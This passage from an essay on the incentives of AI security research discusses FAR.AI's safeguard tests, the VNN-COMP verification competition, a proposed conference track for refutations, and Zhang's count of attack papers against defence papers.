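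FAR.AI has turned its tests into a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks protection other companies already provide, though one that passes may still be insecure. A model fails only when testers have got past its safeguards, so nobody has to assume that attackers could. This avoids Herley's objection to necessity claims.

The closest equivalent for certificates is VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition. Cullen and colleagues praise it for comparing tools on the same problems and hardware, but note that it omits randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods. They also recommend copying OpenDP, an open library for differential privacy whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it. Such checks test whether the proofs and code are correct, but not whether attackers will stay inside the ball.

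### A place to publish refutations

A refutation does little good if people who rely on the original claim never hear of it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want machine-learning conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, in which the criticised researchers would take part in peer review. Reviewers have only a few weeks to examine a new paper, but finding and demonstrating a serious flaw often takes much longer. Criticism now tends to appear on blogs and social media, where experts don't review it and it may be hard to find later. Even a reviewed critique can go largely unread. One reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

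They chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct but still be presented misleadingly. The distinction applies to certificates, since a critic might reproduce every number reported for a certified filter and still object to calling the filter "secure".

The track would give researchers a reason to test published claims of all three kinds, and give readers a way to find the results. It wouldn't cover claims that companies make only in their marketing, or products that researchers can't examine. A prestigious track could also lead researchers to attack famous papers and neglect obscure ones that companies use.

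### Rewarding defence research

Some researchers think the field already rewards attacks too much. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences. Among papers from security conferences and journals, 189 were about attacks and 90 about defences, while those from AI venues were nearly balanced, with 332 and 297.

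The totals depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose, so they can't establish how large the imbalance is across the whole field. If a paper counts once for each review that cites it, there are 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which contributes 172 attack papers and only five defence papers, lowers the ratio to 1.1. Leaving out a review of certified robustness instead, with 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises it to 1.9.

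Zhang's argument about standards of proof is stronger. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a general claim is easier to refute than to prove. But researchers can reduce it by making narrower claims for their defences. Reviewers can also ask attack papers to specify the attacker's budget and access, since the claim that an attack threatens real systems needs evidence too.

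Zhang considers two replies. The first is that researchers have to discover how systems fail before they can protect them, so a surplus of attack papers may be appropriate. Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for well-studied ones such as adversarial examples, where the gap persisted as the field grew. The second is that good defences already exist but companies struggle to deploy them, so engineering would help more than further papers. Zhang thinks this may be true in some areas, and proposes no specific remedy.

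Rewarding defences and publishing refutations could conflict, since a track for refutations would give attackers another way to earn credit. A conference could do both by asking each defence paper to state its failure condition and then attaching the results of later attacks to the paper, including failed ones. Researchers would get credit for defences that survived serious attacks, and readers could see how serious those attacks had been.
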